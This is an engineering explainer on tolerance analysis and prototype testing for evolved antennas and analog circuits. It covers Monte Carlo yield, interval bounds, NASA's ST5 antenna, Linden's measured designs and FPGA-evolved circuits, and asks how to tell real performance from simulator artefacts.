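The reciprocity check and a comparison between coarse and fine meshes were part of earlier system tests, and the team did not apply them to every result in the 24-task comparison. All the full simulations used CST's finite element solver, so a consistent error in its mesh could pass the remaining checks. Comparison with the layered theory might reveal a large error of that kind, but not one smaller than the theory's own errors.

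The theory and the CST model also both assume that the panel is a perfectly regular pattern that repeats forever, and they use the same material properties and exactly the specified dimensions. The best honeycomb in one of the published examples has a coating 0.0857 mm thick. If the workshop applies 0.01 mm too much, the coating is 12% thicker than in either model, and agreement between the two doesn't show how that panel will perform.

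## Monte Carlo and worst-case analysis of manufacturing tolerances

No workshop builds a design exactly as drawn. Tolerance analysis simulates many copies of a design, each with small manufacturing errors, to predict how many built copies will meet the specification. It can also show that a score depends on one exact geometry, either because the design is fragile or because the score is a simulator artefact.

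### Estimating the yield

The usual method is Monte Carlo analysis, which has three steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each dimension or component value, based on the manufacturing process.
2. Draw a random value from each distribution and simulate the resulting copy.
3. Repeat this n times and count the copies, k, that meet the specification.

The estimated yield and its standard error are

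Y = k/n

standard error = √(Y(1 − Y)/n)

If 180 of 200 copies pass, the estimated yield is 90% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the true yield is probably between 86% and 94%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many simulations. The standard error does not depend on the number of varying dimensions, so an antenna with 30 dimensions needs no more samples than one with three.

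When every copy passes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n. After 300 passes in a row, the failure rate is probably below 1%. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the approximation is poor for small samples. For five passes, the exact limit is 45%.

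A few trials can easily miss a high failure rate. The earlier 2 GHz antenna with a 0.5% bandwidth works only if its overall size is within 0.25% of the drawing. If the workshop's size errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.195%, or about 0.15 mm on a 75 mm wire, 20% of builds fail. The probability that five random copies all pass is still 0.8⁵ = 0.33, and it takes 14 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

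The result also depends on how realistic the distributions are. Suppose a wire has ten sections, each with a length error of 0.1 mm standard deviation. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total length has a standard deviation of 0.32 mm. If a badly set tool gives every section the same error, the standard deviation is 1 mm. A simulation that draws each length independently would underestimate the spread in this second case.

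In *Image Classifier Based Generative Method for Planar Antenna Design* (2024), Zhong, Dou and colleagues designed an antenna for augmented-reality glasses from six metal rectangles in a space of 22 by 5 mm. They simulated the final design again with random changes of up to 10% in its dimensions, and judged from the plotted curves that it tolerated them. They did not count how many of the altered copies met the target, so the yield is unknown. If each dimension varied in proportion to its size, the length of the longest rectangle changed by up to 2.1 mm and the width of the narrowest by only 0.04 mm. Etching tends to move every edge by a similar distance, so the test was probably too harsh on long parts and may have been too lenient on narrow ones.

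### Worst sampled case and guaranteed bounds

A satellite carries one or two copies of an antenna that nobody can replace, so its designers may care more about the worst copy than about the yield. The simplest estimate of the worst case is the worst result among the simulated copies, but this is usually too optimistic because random samples rarely include the worst combination of errors.

For example, if ten quantities can each be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, their largest possible sum is 12. If all values in the range are equally likely, the largest sum is typically about 10.9 in 100 random samples and still only about 11.6 in a million.

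Interval arithmetic finds a limit without sampling, by calculating with whole ranges instead of single values. It adds two ranges by adding their lower ends and their upper ends, so the range for the sum of the ten quantities is exactly 8 to 12. The result includes the value from every possible combination, but it can be too wide when a variable appears more than once. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range of −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero.

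Interval arithmetic needs a formula that connects the dimensions to the performance, but for most antennas there is only a solver. *Sensitivity Analysis for Antenna Devices through Interval Arithmetic* (Anselmi, Rocca and Massa, 2025) fits a surrogate model to a few simulations and applies interval arithmetic to the surrogate's formula. The test case was a flat antenna for 3.5 GHz in which the thickness of one layer could vary by 3%. The surrogate method needed six simulations and took 24 minutes, while 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations took about 30 days. Its bounds contained all the Monte Carlo results.

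With four parameters varying, the bounds were about 2.5 times as wide as the range of those results in one plane through the antenna and 3.5 times as wide in another. For a row of 50 simple antennas, they were about 4.1 times as wide. An engineer who accepted only designs whose bounds met the specification would therefore reject many that almost never fail.

Anselmi and colleagues attribute the widening to overestimation that builds up as the method adds more intervals. Some of the gap must also come from Monte Carlo sampling, because at one point their first test function is the sum of ten quantities described above, for which the interval limits are exact and a million random samples fall short of them. They also write that the number of Monte Carlo simulations grows rapidly with the number of parameters, which is true for finding the worst combination but not for estimating yield.

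The guarantee applies only to the surrogate's formula. In a test with one varying parameter, some Monte Carlo results fell outside the bounds when the surrogate was trained on five or fewer simulations. Six simulations per parameter were enough in all the reported tests, but that is only a rule of thumb. As with any surrogate, errors in the solver carry over to the result.

### Perturbed scoring in the ST5 project

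Tolerance analysis can also be part of the search. NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three small satellites that measured the Earth's magnetosphere, and Lohn and colleagues evolved an antenna for them to these requirements:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz, with VSWR below 1.2 |
| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz, with VSWR below 1.5 |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, in every direction around it |
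| Size | Under 15.24 cm in height and diameter |
| Mass | Under 165 g |

Lohn and colleagues used two genetic algorithms, one of which allowed the antenna's arms to branch. The branching algorithm simulated each design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. The team describes this score as a conservative estimate of how the antenna would perform when built, but does not give the number of repeats or the size of the changes. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, also randomised the designs to imitate manufacturing errors and kept the worse score.

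Each score was the product of three terms, and lower was better. The first term penalised a poor impedance match, meaning any VSWR above 1.1. The second added up how far the gain fell below 0.5 dBic, sampled every 5 degrees. The third counted the directions where the gain was below about 0 dBic. The 0.5 dBic target was half a decibel above the requirement, to allow for simulation errors, which was twice the margin in the TDRS-C search.

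The repeated scoring also had limits. A design that fails in 20% of builds would survive five trials about a third of the time, so about 330 of 1,000 such designs would get through. If the program scores survivors again, with five new trials in each of ten generations, such a design's chance of passing them all is about 1 in 70,000. If the program keeps the original score, a lucky design can stay in the population indefinitely. In either case, the engineer should test the winner with new random samples, because the search has already used the old ones to choose it.

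The changes also left out wire length, which strongly affects an antenna's resonant frequency. Changes to angles and radii might not show how much worse a design would perform if every wire were slightly too long.

Lohn and colleagues report that antennas evolved with this noise tended to work over a wider range of frequencies than those evolved without it. This is plausible, because small changes in shape shift the resonance, and a design with a wide response loses less performance when that happens. But the paper gives no bandwidths for antennas evolved without noise, and the team did not compare its algorithms over repeated runs.

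None of the random changes tested the model of the ground plane. The spacecraft was 54.2 cm across, or 13 to 15 wavelengths, which made it slow to simulate, so every search run used an infinite ground plane. The team then analysed the designs on a finite plane with the shape and size of the top of the spacecraft. They considered the infinite plane accurate enough to find several good designs, but do not report how much the gain changed on the finite one.

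The team built the best design from each algorithm. The branching antenna was in flight-qualification tests when NASA changed the launch vehicle. The new, lower orbit also required a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40 degrees of the axis. The existing design could not meet this requirement because the signals from its four identical arms cancelled along the axis. Linden and colleagues switched to a single arm and raised the gain targets to 2 dB above the acceptable minimum. Because the satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions per minute, the new score also rewarded uniform gain around the axis.

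The team also ruled out branches, because branching antennas had proved difficult to make precisely enough. The noise in the first search had favoured designs that tolerated errors of an assumed size, but had not made them easy to build accurately. The team modified the software and evolved a new antenna in less than a month. It met the requirements in chamber tests and flew in March 2006.

ST5 is therefore an example of preventing designs that work only in the simulator. The team does not report any design that had a good nominal score but scored poorly with noise, or say how many designs the noise eliminated.

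### Component values and faults in evolved circuits

For circuits, there is a direct comparison between searches with and without perturbed scoring. Li, Zou and Hu (2018), in *A Novel Evolutionary Algorithm for Designing Robust Analog Filters*, evolved filters from resistors, capacitors and inductors. They used four methods:

- An ordinary search scored each circuit with its exact component values.
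- A single-sample search changed all the values at random before scoring each circuit once.
- A ten-sample search scored each circuit with ten sets of random changes and added up the results.
- A tuning method took the best circuit from the ordinary search, kept its structure and adjusted only the component values, again with ten samples per score.

The random changes had a standard deviation of 20% of each component's value. The team ran each method 15 times and tested the filters with 10,000 random sets of component values at each of five levels of variation, from 10% to 50%.

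For the low-pass filter, which passes frequencies below 1 kHz and blocks those above 2 kHz, the single-sample search produced the smallest average deviation from the ideal response. The ten-sample search produced the smallest variation between copies. Both results held at every level of variation. All the searches ran a similar number of simulations, so the single-sample search could try ten times as many circuits as the ten-sample search.

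Tuning the values was less reliable. For a high-pass filter, it reduced the standard deviation of the error from 7.21 to 1.15 but made the average response much worse. For the low-pass filter, it made performance less consistent. Li and colleagues suggest that ten samples may have been too few to measure robustness accurately, which would have misled the search.

Selecting the circuit with the best average makes sampling error a bigger problem. The average of ten samples has a standard error of 0.32 times the standard deviation of a single sample. Among 10,000 equally robust circuits, the one with the luckiest samples would appear better than it is by about 3.85 × 0.32 = 1.2 single-sample standard deviations. A search can exploit these random errors in the same way as errors in the solver. Testing the finished filters with 10,000 new samples avoids this bias.

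The study measures sensitivity to large changes in component values, not manufacturing yield. With a standard deviation of 20%, about a third of the components in each copy are more than 20% off their intended values, while manufacturers commonly sell resistors accurate to 1% or 5%. The team did not set a pass mark or build the filters, and its simulations used ideal components.

Unlike manufacturing tolerances, which change every component slightly, a fault damages one component severely. Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009), in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, evolved low-pass filters to keep working after a partial short circuit or partial disconnection. They simulated a partial short by connecting a resistor across a component, and a partial disconnection by putting a resistor in series with it. For each resistor value, the program damaged every component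 in turn and recorded the worst result.

Testing every possible resistor value would take too long, so the search used one or two. For partial shorts, the best results came from scoring each circuit both undamaged and with a 500 ohm resistor. The program also merged identical components connected side by side or end to end, so the search could not gain robustness by duplicating parts.

With worst-case scoring, the program can reject a candidate as soon as one damaged version scores below the worst circuit in the current population, without testing other faults. This shortcut reduced the number of simulations by a factor of about four to six, so the whole search needed only two or three times as many simulations as an ordinary search. The same shortcut would work for worst-case scoring with manufacturing errors.

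The best circuit for tolerating partial shorts lost 6.27% of its performance when damaged, measured by the area under its frequency response. The best one for tolerating partial disconnections lost 3.52%, although its response was less accurate when undamaged. A circuit from an ordinary search stopped working as a filter after a partial short and deteriorated severely after a partial disconnection. The robust circuits had nine or ten components each and were no more complicated than the ordinary one.

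These results do not show how the circuits would cope with ordinary manufacturing errors, a question Kim and colleagues left to future work. They did get some indication when they replaced the evolved component values with standard ones in preparation for building the circuits. In the standard series they used, the nearest value can be up to about 11% away. The robust filters showed no significant loss of performance, but the performance of the team's "tamper-evident" circuits, which are meant to fail after any modification, did change.

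### Errors that every sample shares

Tolerance analysis can expose an artefact only if the false performance disappears when the dimensions change slightly. For example, suppose a solver adds a false 10 dB when the gap between two wires is within 0.02 mm of a particular value, and manufacturing errors in the gap have a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. If the design is at the centre of that range, a random copy has a 16% chance of keeping the false gain. The chance that five copies all keep it is about 1 in 10,000, so worst-case scoring would almost certainly reject the design. If the solver instead adds the false gain anywhere within 0.5 mm of that value, practically every copy will have it, and the design will look both excellent and robust.

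A real antenna that works only at one exact spacing and a simulator artefact that depends on that spacing fail a tolerance test in the same way. Either is a reason not to build the design as it stands, but the engineer needs a more accurate simulation or a very precise prototype to tell them apart.

Perturbation would also not reveal the false gain of 1.1 dB that NEC2 computed for Cebik's pair of wires 2 inches apart. A 5% manufacturing error would change that spacing by only 0.1 inch. Interpolating between Cebik's figures suggests that this would change the false gain by about 0.1 dB, so even the worst simulated copy would keep most of it.

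Physics that the model leaves out is harder still to detect, because it is missing from every sample. Kim and colleagues built two filters evolved for robustness and two tamper-evident ones evolved for sensitivity. All four gave 910 to 960 mV at low frequencies, where the simulation predicted 1 V. The shortfall in both types suggests a common cause, which the team does not identify. An extra 80 to 200 ohms between the source and the load would be enough to cause it, and the wire in real inductors could supply some of that. If the simulation gave inductors no resistance, varying the component values would not have revealed the problem, however many samples the team used.

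One way around this is to vary the model as well as the design. Li and colleagues describe how the robotics researcher Nick Jakobi randomly varied details of the simulator so that evolved robot controllers could not depend on them. An engineer could do the same for a filter by giving each simulated inductor a random, realistic resistance, or for an antenna by changing the size of the ground plane between samples. This works only for omissions the engineer has thought of, and for antennas each sample may take far longer to simulate.

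### Shapes that a workshop can make

Some designs are ambiguous even before manufacturing errors are considered. This often happens when a search builds an antenna from small pieces of metal and decides separately whether to include each piece or connection. *Towards Manufacturing-Friendly Shapes in Discrete Topology Optimization* (Neuman, Capek and colleagues, 2026) identifies several features that cause problems in antennas made from a sheet of copper triangles.

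In a point connection, two triangles in the antenna model touch only at a corner. One method-of-moments solver treats the triangles as unconnected, but other solvers can treat them differently. In a real antenna, slightly too little etching would join them and slightly too much would separate them. Randomly moving the corners in the model may not expose the problem, because the solver applies the same rule to every varied copy.

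The solver can also block the current between two neighbouring triangles with a slot of zero width, but the workshop has to cut a real slot, which changes the antenna. Searches also produce checkerboard patterns, which need very precise manufacture, and isolated islands of metal. The islands are usually harmless on a circuit board but impossible in a structure that has to support itself.

Neuman and colleagues wrote formulas that measure the metal area, point connections, zero-width slots and frequent changes between metal and empty space. Engineers can have a search minimise these while it optimises electrical performance, or use the formulas to inspect a finished design. The formulas add almost nothing to the computing time.

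The manufacturing measures reduce performance, which the team measured mainly by the Q-factor. A small antenna with a higher Q-factor stores more energy relative to what it radiates and usually has a narrower bandwidth. For a 597 MHz antenna measuring 100 by 50 mm, a search without the manufacturing measures reached a Q-factor 13% above the theoretical minimum. With measures for metal area, point connections and slots, the Q-factor was slightly higher, but the team could make the antenna without altering its shape. In other searches, removing zero-width slots also reduced performance only slightly, while limiting frequent changes between metal and empty space reduced it more.

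Because the measures are goals, not rules, a search may accept a few point connections in return for better performance. An engineer still has to count the point connections in the winning design and either remove them or simulate the design with them joined and with them separated.

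## Building and measuring prototypes

A simulation includes only the physics that its programmers and users put into it. A prototype has real resistance, solder joints, sheet edges and stray capacitance. Measuring one can therefore expose an error that all the simulations share and nobody thought to look for, although the test equipment adds errors of its own.

### How engineers measure an antenna

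Impedance is the easier property to measure. The engineer connects the antenna to a network analyser, which sends a known signal down the cable and measures how much comes back. According to Linden, the surroundings make little difference unless nearby metal interacts with the antenna.

Measuring gain takes more care because walls and floors reflect radio waves. Engineers usually do it in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with material that absorbs the waves. A transmitting antenna stands at one end and the prototype sits on a turntable at the other. The engineer turns the prototype a few degrees at a time and records the received power, which gives one slice through the radiation pattern. An ordinary antenna has the same pattern when it receives as when it transmits, so one test covers both uses.

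The two antennas must be well apart, because stored fields that never travel away from an antenna would distort a reading taken close to it. A common rule for the minimum distance is 2D²/λ, where D is the antenna's largest dimension. For a Yagi antenna 0.9 m long that Linden tested near 1.73 GHz, the rule gives about 9 m. Linden used an outdoor range about 790 m long. Outdoor ranges have room for long distances, but weather and reflections off the ground interfere with the measurements.

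These readings show only the shape of the pattern. To find the absolute gain, the engineer swaps the prototype for a standard gain horn, an antenna whose gain is known, and compares the received power. Without this step, the engineer can miss an artefact. If a supergain design turns 90% of its power into heat, its whole pattern drops by 10 dB but keeps its shape, and a test of relative gain would seem to confirm the simulation.

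### What can distort the result

The prototype may differ from the drawing. This matters more for scale models, which engineers use when the full-size antenna is too large or its frequency too low for the test range. An antenna with every dimension divided by four behaves almost identically at four times the frequency, but a workshop error of 0.5 mm on the quarter-size model is equivalent to an error of 2 mm on the full-size antenna.

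Cables can make an antenna seem better matched than it is. The reflected signal passes through the cable twice, so a cable that loses 1 dB each way makes a true VSWR of 3 measure as 2.3 unless the engineer calibrates for the loss. Current can also flow on the outside of the cable, making the cable radiate as part of the antenna. Connectors cause small reflections that add to the antenna's own reflection or partly cancel it.

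The ground plane used in a test affects an antenna's radiation pattern. With Linden's crooked-wire antenna, for example, the edges of the plane caused ripple in the pattern. An antenna that performs well on a laboratory ground plane may not perform as well on a spacecraft with a different shape.

Finally, a mismatch between the antenna and the equipment makes the gain read low, because some of the signal reflects before the receiver can measure it. Linden calculates the loss in decibels from the VSWR:

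loss = −10 log₁₀{1 − [(VSWR − 1)/(VSWR + 1)]²}

The loss from impedance mismatch is 0.04 dB at a VSWR of 1.2 and 1.25 dB at a VSWR of 3. An engineer can add this loss back to the measured gain or remove it with an adjustable matching device. Either method gives the gain of a perfectly matched antenna, which is higher than a user will get by connecting the antenna directly.

### Linden's computed and measured values

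Linden built several kinds of evolved antennas. The table includes a feed antenna, which collects the signal that a dish reflects to its focus. Sidelobes are the weaker beams an antenna forms in unwanted directions.

| Antenna | Quantity | Computed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded monopole | Gain variation across the sky at 1,600 MHz | Under 1.25 dB | Under 4 dB, over nearly all of it |
| Loaded monopole | Gain variation from 1,400 to 1,800 MHz | About 6 dB | About 6 dB, except near the horizon |
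| Evolved Yagi | Gain | 17.6 dB | 17.0 dB |
| Conventional Yagi | Gain | 17.0 dB | 16.2 dB |
| Arecibo feed | Strongest sidelobe at 235 MHz | 27.5 dB below main beam | 28 dB below |
| Arecibo feed | Strongest sidelobe from 223 to 243 MHz | 25.2 dB below | 23 dB below |
| Six-wire antenna | Centre frequency | 1,600 MHz | 1,550 MHz |

The loaded monopole is a vertical wire with a folded wire attached, and the search set six of its dimensions. The workshop built the antenna to within about 1 mm, although its smallest dimension was 2.4 mm. The measured patterns still resembled the computed ones, apart from ripple and a loss of signal near the horizon, which Linden attributed to the finite metal sheet. The design therefore seems to tolerate fairly large construction errors.

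Linden measured only the antenna's relative gain, because the aim was to check the directional pattern. The computed impedance had a resistance of 133 ohms and a reactance of 229 ohms. On a 50-ohm cable, that gives a VSWR of about 11, with 69% of the power reflected. The problem is a missing requirement, since the search ignored impedance, and even a perfect match between the computed and measured patterns would not have revealed it.

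The high-gain Yagi provides the most informative comparison in the thesis because Linden also built and tested a conventional design of the same length. Both were quarter-scale models of 432 MHz antennas. The measured gain was about 0.6 dB below the computed value for the evolved antenna and 0.8 dB below it for the conventional one. If the search had exploited an error in NEC2, the evolved antenna should have fallen short by more than the conventional one. Instead, its measured advantage was 0.8 dB, slightly larger than the 0.6 dB that NEC2 predicted.

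Linden attributed both shortfalls to uncertainty in the standard horn's gain. That uncertainty had a standard deviation of only 0.17 dB, so it alone is unlikely to explain shortfalls of 0.6 to 0.8 dB. Terrain reflections added fluctuations of about 0.3 dB, and the total uncertainty in absolute gain was about 0.5 dB. The comparison between the antennas is more reliable, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 dB, because any error in the horn's gain affects both antennas equally.

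The evolved Yagi's advantage also depends on correcting for mismatch. Its VSWR was between 2.5 and 3 over most of the band, which means a mismatch loss of 0.9 to 1.25 dB. If the antenna were connected directly to the cable, this loss would cancel or outweigh its advantage over the conventional antenna, unless that antenna was also badly matched.

The feed for the Arecibo radio telescope needed weak sidelobes to avoid picking up nearby radio and television towers. It was a row of 13 parallel wires over a ground plane, unlike the branching trees that Linden tried for the same purpose. The sidelobes had to be at least 25 dB below the main beam, and in simulation they were throughout the most important band, 223 to 243 MHz. Linden tested a one-sixth-scale model at 13 frequencies in the equivalent band, measuring one of the two main planes of the pattern. The model missed the target at five of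 them, and its worst sidelobe was 23 dB below the main beam.

Linden describes the computed and measured patterns as comparable, and the differences between them could come from the test range. A small stray reflection can distort the measurement of sidelobes this weak. If the true sidelobe is 27.5 dB below the main beam and a stray signal is 35 dB below it, the reading can be anywhere from 24.4 to 32.3 dB below the main beam. The model's wires could also have been slightly inaccurate, since the workshop's estimated accuracy of 0.5 mm is equivalent to 3 mm at full size.

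The measured VSWR of this feed was better than predicted at the edges of the band, reaching at most 3.7 where NEC2 had calculated up to 8.5. An engineer should question a surprisingly good result as much as a bad one. Cable loss could lower the reading, but it would also have lowered the mid-band readings, where measurement and simulation agreed.

The six-wire antenna was a crooked wire like the seven-wire one described earlier. Linden writes that its centre frequency shifted by 50 MHz because the workshop did not make it exactly to specification, and that the results otherwise matched the computations very well. You would expect a 3% shift if every dimension were about 3% too large, which is nearly 3 mm on the antenna's height of 8.66 cm. An engineer could test Linden's explanation by measuring where the bends in the finished wire are and simulating that shape. If NEC2 then gives a centre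 frequency of 1,550 MHz, the workshop caused the shift. If it still gives 1,600 MHz, the model or the measurement is wrong.

### ST5's chamber tests

Lohn and colleagues tested the first ST5 antenna, which had branching arms, in an anechoic chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They call the antenna 100% compliant with the mission's performance requirements but report that its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attribute the excess to mismatch in the test equipment and predict that the antenna would meet the limits after proper matching. They report no second measurement to confirm this.

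The explanation is plausible because the transmit limit of 1.2 is strict. At that VSWR, the antenna reflects only 0.8% of the power. If an antenna with a true VSWR of 1.17 is measured through a connector that would show 1.05 on its own, the analyser could read anything from 1.11 to 1.23, depending on the distance between the two reflections. The same connector could also make an antenna with a true VSWR of 1.23 appear to pass, so the possibility of equipment error is not by itself evidence that the antenna meets the limit.

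Replacing the antenna with a precision 50 ohm load, while leaving the rest of the equipment in place, tests whether the equipment is causing a high voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) reading. The load reflects almost nothing, so nearly all of the measured reflection comes from the equipment. If the analyser reads 1.02 with the load, the equipment could raise an antenna's true VSWR of 1.2 to no more than about 1.22. Any larger excess must come from the antenna or its mounting.

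The engineer can also insert a short piece of good cable between the suspect connector and the antenna. This changes how the reflections from the connector and the antenna combine, so the reading should change if the connector is contributing. The most direct test is to correct the mismatch and measure the antenna again.

Lohn and colleagues also mention that the flight antenna might use a simple transmission line to improve the match, though in simulation, small changes to the feed point appeared to make this unnecessary. If the test equipment had caused the whole excess, neither change would be needed. The practical effect was probably small anyway, because even a VSWR of 1.3 reflects only 1.7% of the power.

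By building the prototype, Lohn and colleagues also found a problem that the fitness function did not measure. The branching antenna was slightly difficult to make without automated wire-forming and soldering machines, and the team later ruled out branches because they were hard to build precisely.

The team also measured antennas on a mock-up of the spacecraft, which had edges, whereas the search had assumed an infinite ground plane. Each satellite carried one antenna on top and one underneath. Linden and colleagues report an efficiency of 38% with two conventionally designed antennas, 93% with two evolved antennas, and 80% with one of each. These figures are good evidence that the evolved design was useful on the satellite, but they compare it with the conventional antenna rather than with its own simulation.

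### Six free-form antennas from 2026

*Unsupervised Surrogate-Assisted Synthesis of Free-Form Planar Antenna Topologies for IoT Applications* (Askaripour, Bekasiewicz and Koziel, 2026) compares simulations and measurements of six flat antennas with irregular outlines. A program generated random shapes, selected promising ones and adjusted more than 50 dimensions with a gradient-based search, which moves in the direction that improves the score. This method can exploit a simulator's errors in the same way as an evolutionary algorithm, although it isn't one.

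Three antennas had to work from 5 to 6 GHz and three from 6 to 7 GHz, reflecting no more than a tenth of the power (−10 dB). The search used a target of −11 dB to leave a 1 dB margin. In the built antennas, the highest reflection in the band differed from the simulated value by 0.02 to 1.42 dB, and designs 2 and 4 slightly missed the −10 dB requirement. A 1 dB margin is too small to cover the largest difference.

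Askaripour and colleagues list several possible causes of the differences, including manufacturing tolerances, hand assembly, and a simplified model that left out solder joints. They then tested the effect of manufacturing tolerances with a Monte Carlo analysis. Using a surrogate of the solver, they calculated the reflection of 10,000 copies of each design, with a standard deviation of 0.03 mm in the dimensional errors.

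Design 4 had a predicted yield of 75.5%, so about one copy in four should fail, and ordinary manufacturing errors could easily explain the miss. The search had also failed to reach its −11 dB target for this design. Design 2 had a predicted yield of 99.8%. If the assumed errors were realistic, tolerances would cause only one copy in 500 to fail, so the team concluded that something else caused this miss. They suspect the hand-soldered feed at the edge of the metal shape.

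That conclusion is better supported than the ST5 team's explanation, because Askaripour and colleagues used a calculation that could have contradicted their first idea, and for design 2 it did. But they reached the soldering explanation by elimination. They could test it by rebuilding design 2 with a new joint, or by adding the joint to the model. The yield analysis also can't rule out an error in the solver's model, because it used the same model.

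### Circuits that worked on one chip

Evolved circuits can also work in hardware. The four filters that Kim and colleagues built fell short of their simulations by less than 1 dB at low frequencies, so the circuit models were roughly right for those filters. The result doesn't show how much performance would vary if a factory made thousands of them.

Circuits evolved directly on a chip show how large that variation can be. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and connections the user sets by loading data. The search loaded each candidate onto the chip and measured it there, without a simulator, so there could be no simulator artefacts. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a block of 100 logic cells, without a clock or outside components.

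The search took two to three weeks, and the final circuit gave a steady 0 V for one tone and 5 V for the other. Only 32 cells contributed to the behaviour. Some had no connected path to the output, but fixing their values made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, which a logic diagram would leave out.

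Thompson then loaded the circuit into a different block of cells on the same chip, and its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit worked across the temperatures the chip had been exposed to during the search, a range of about 10 °C, but its output became unsteady when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C.

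Thompson's paper does not report a test on a second chip, though he expected that the circuit might fail on one. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter ran that test in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), using a different circuit and a newer type of FPGA. They evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two produced no measurable output. The third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original.

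A simple oscillator designed by hand ran on all four chips tested, at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, so it tolerated a difference of about 6% in the chips' speed. The evolved oscillator had only needed to work on one chip, so the search did not penalize designs that depended on that chip's peculiarities.

If one prototype works, the formula used earlier for Monte Carlo samples shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of copies would fail. Three working prototypes lower that limit to 63%. An engineer with a reliable model can learn more from a prototype by measuring its actual dimensions, checking that the simulation predicts its performance, and then using the same model for tolerance analysis. Thompson had no model of the effects that the circuit used, and proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages to score it.

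### Why successful prototypes do not give an artefact rate

Most of the evolved antennas described here worked roughly as predicted, but their designers had chosen them carefully. Before building the loaded monopole, Linden simulated it at angles and frequencies that the search had not scored. The ST5 team checked its designs on a finite ground plane. The TDRS-C antenna had been simulated with a second solver before its laboratory measurements, which also agreed well with simulation.

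Designers also screened out suspicious designs before building them. Linden included VSWR in the Yagi's fitness function because searches for gain alone produced antennas with extremely low impedances, which seemed to be in supergain and impossible to build. No one measured the branching trees with simulated gains of 20.7 dBi. Teams may also be less likely to publish results from a prototype that fails.

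Suppose 30 of 100 winning designs are artefacts. If the earlier checks reject 90% of the artefacts and 10% of the sound designs, 3 artefacts and 63 sound designs remain. A team that builds five of these at random has a 79% chance that all five are sound. Because of this selection, five successful prototypes would be unsurprising even though 30% of the original winners were artefacts.

To measure how often evolved designs work only in the simulator, a team would have to build a random sample of the winning designs before applying any checks, and build and test some conventional designs in the same way. This would be expensive for satellite antennas but affordable for small printed antennas or circuits with a few cheap components.
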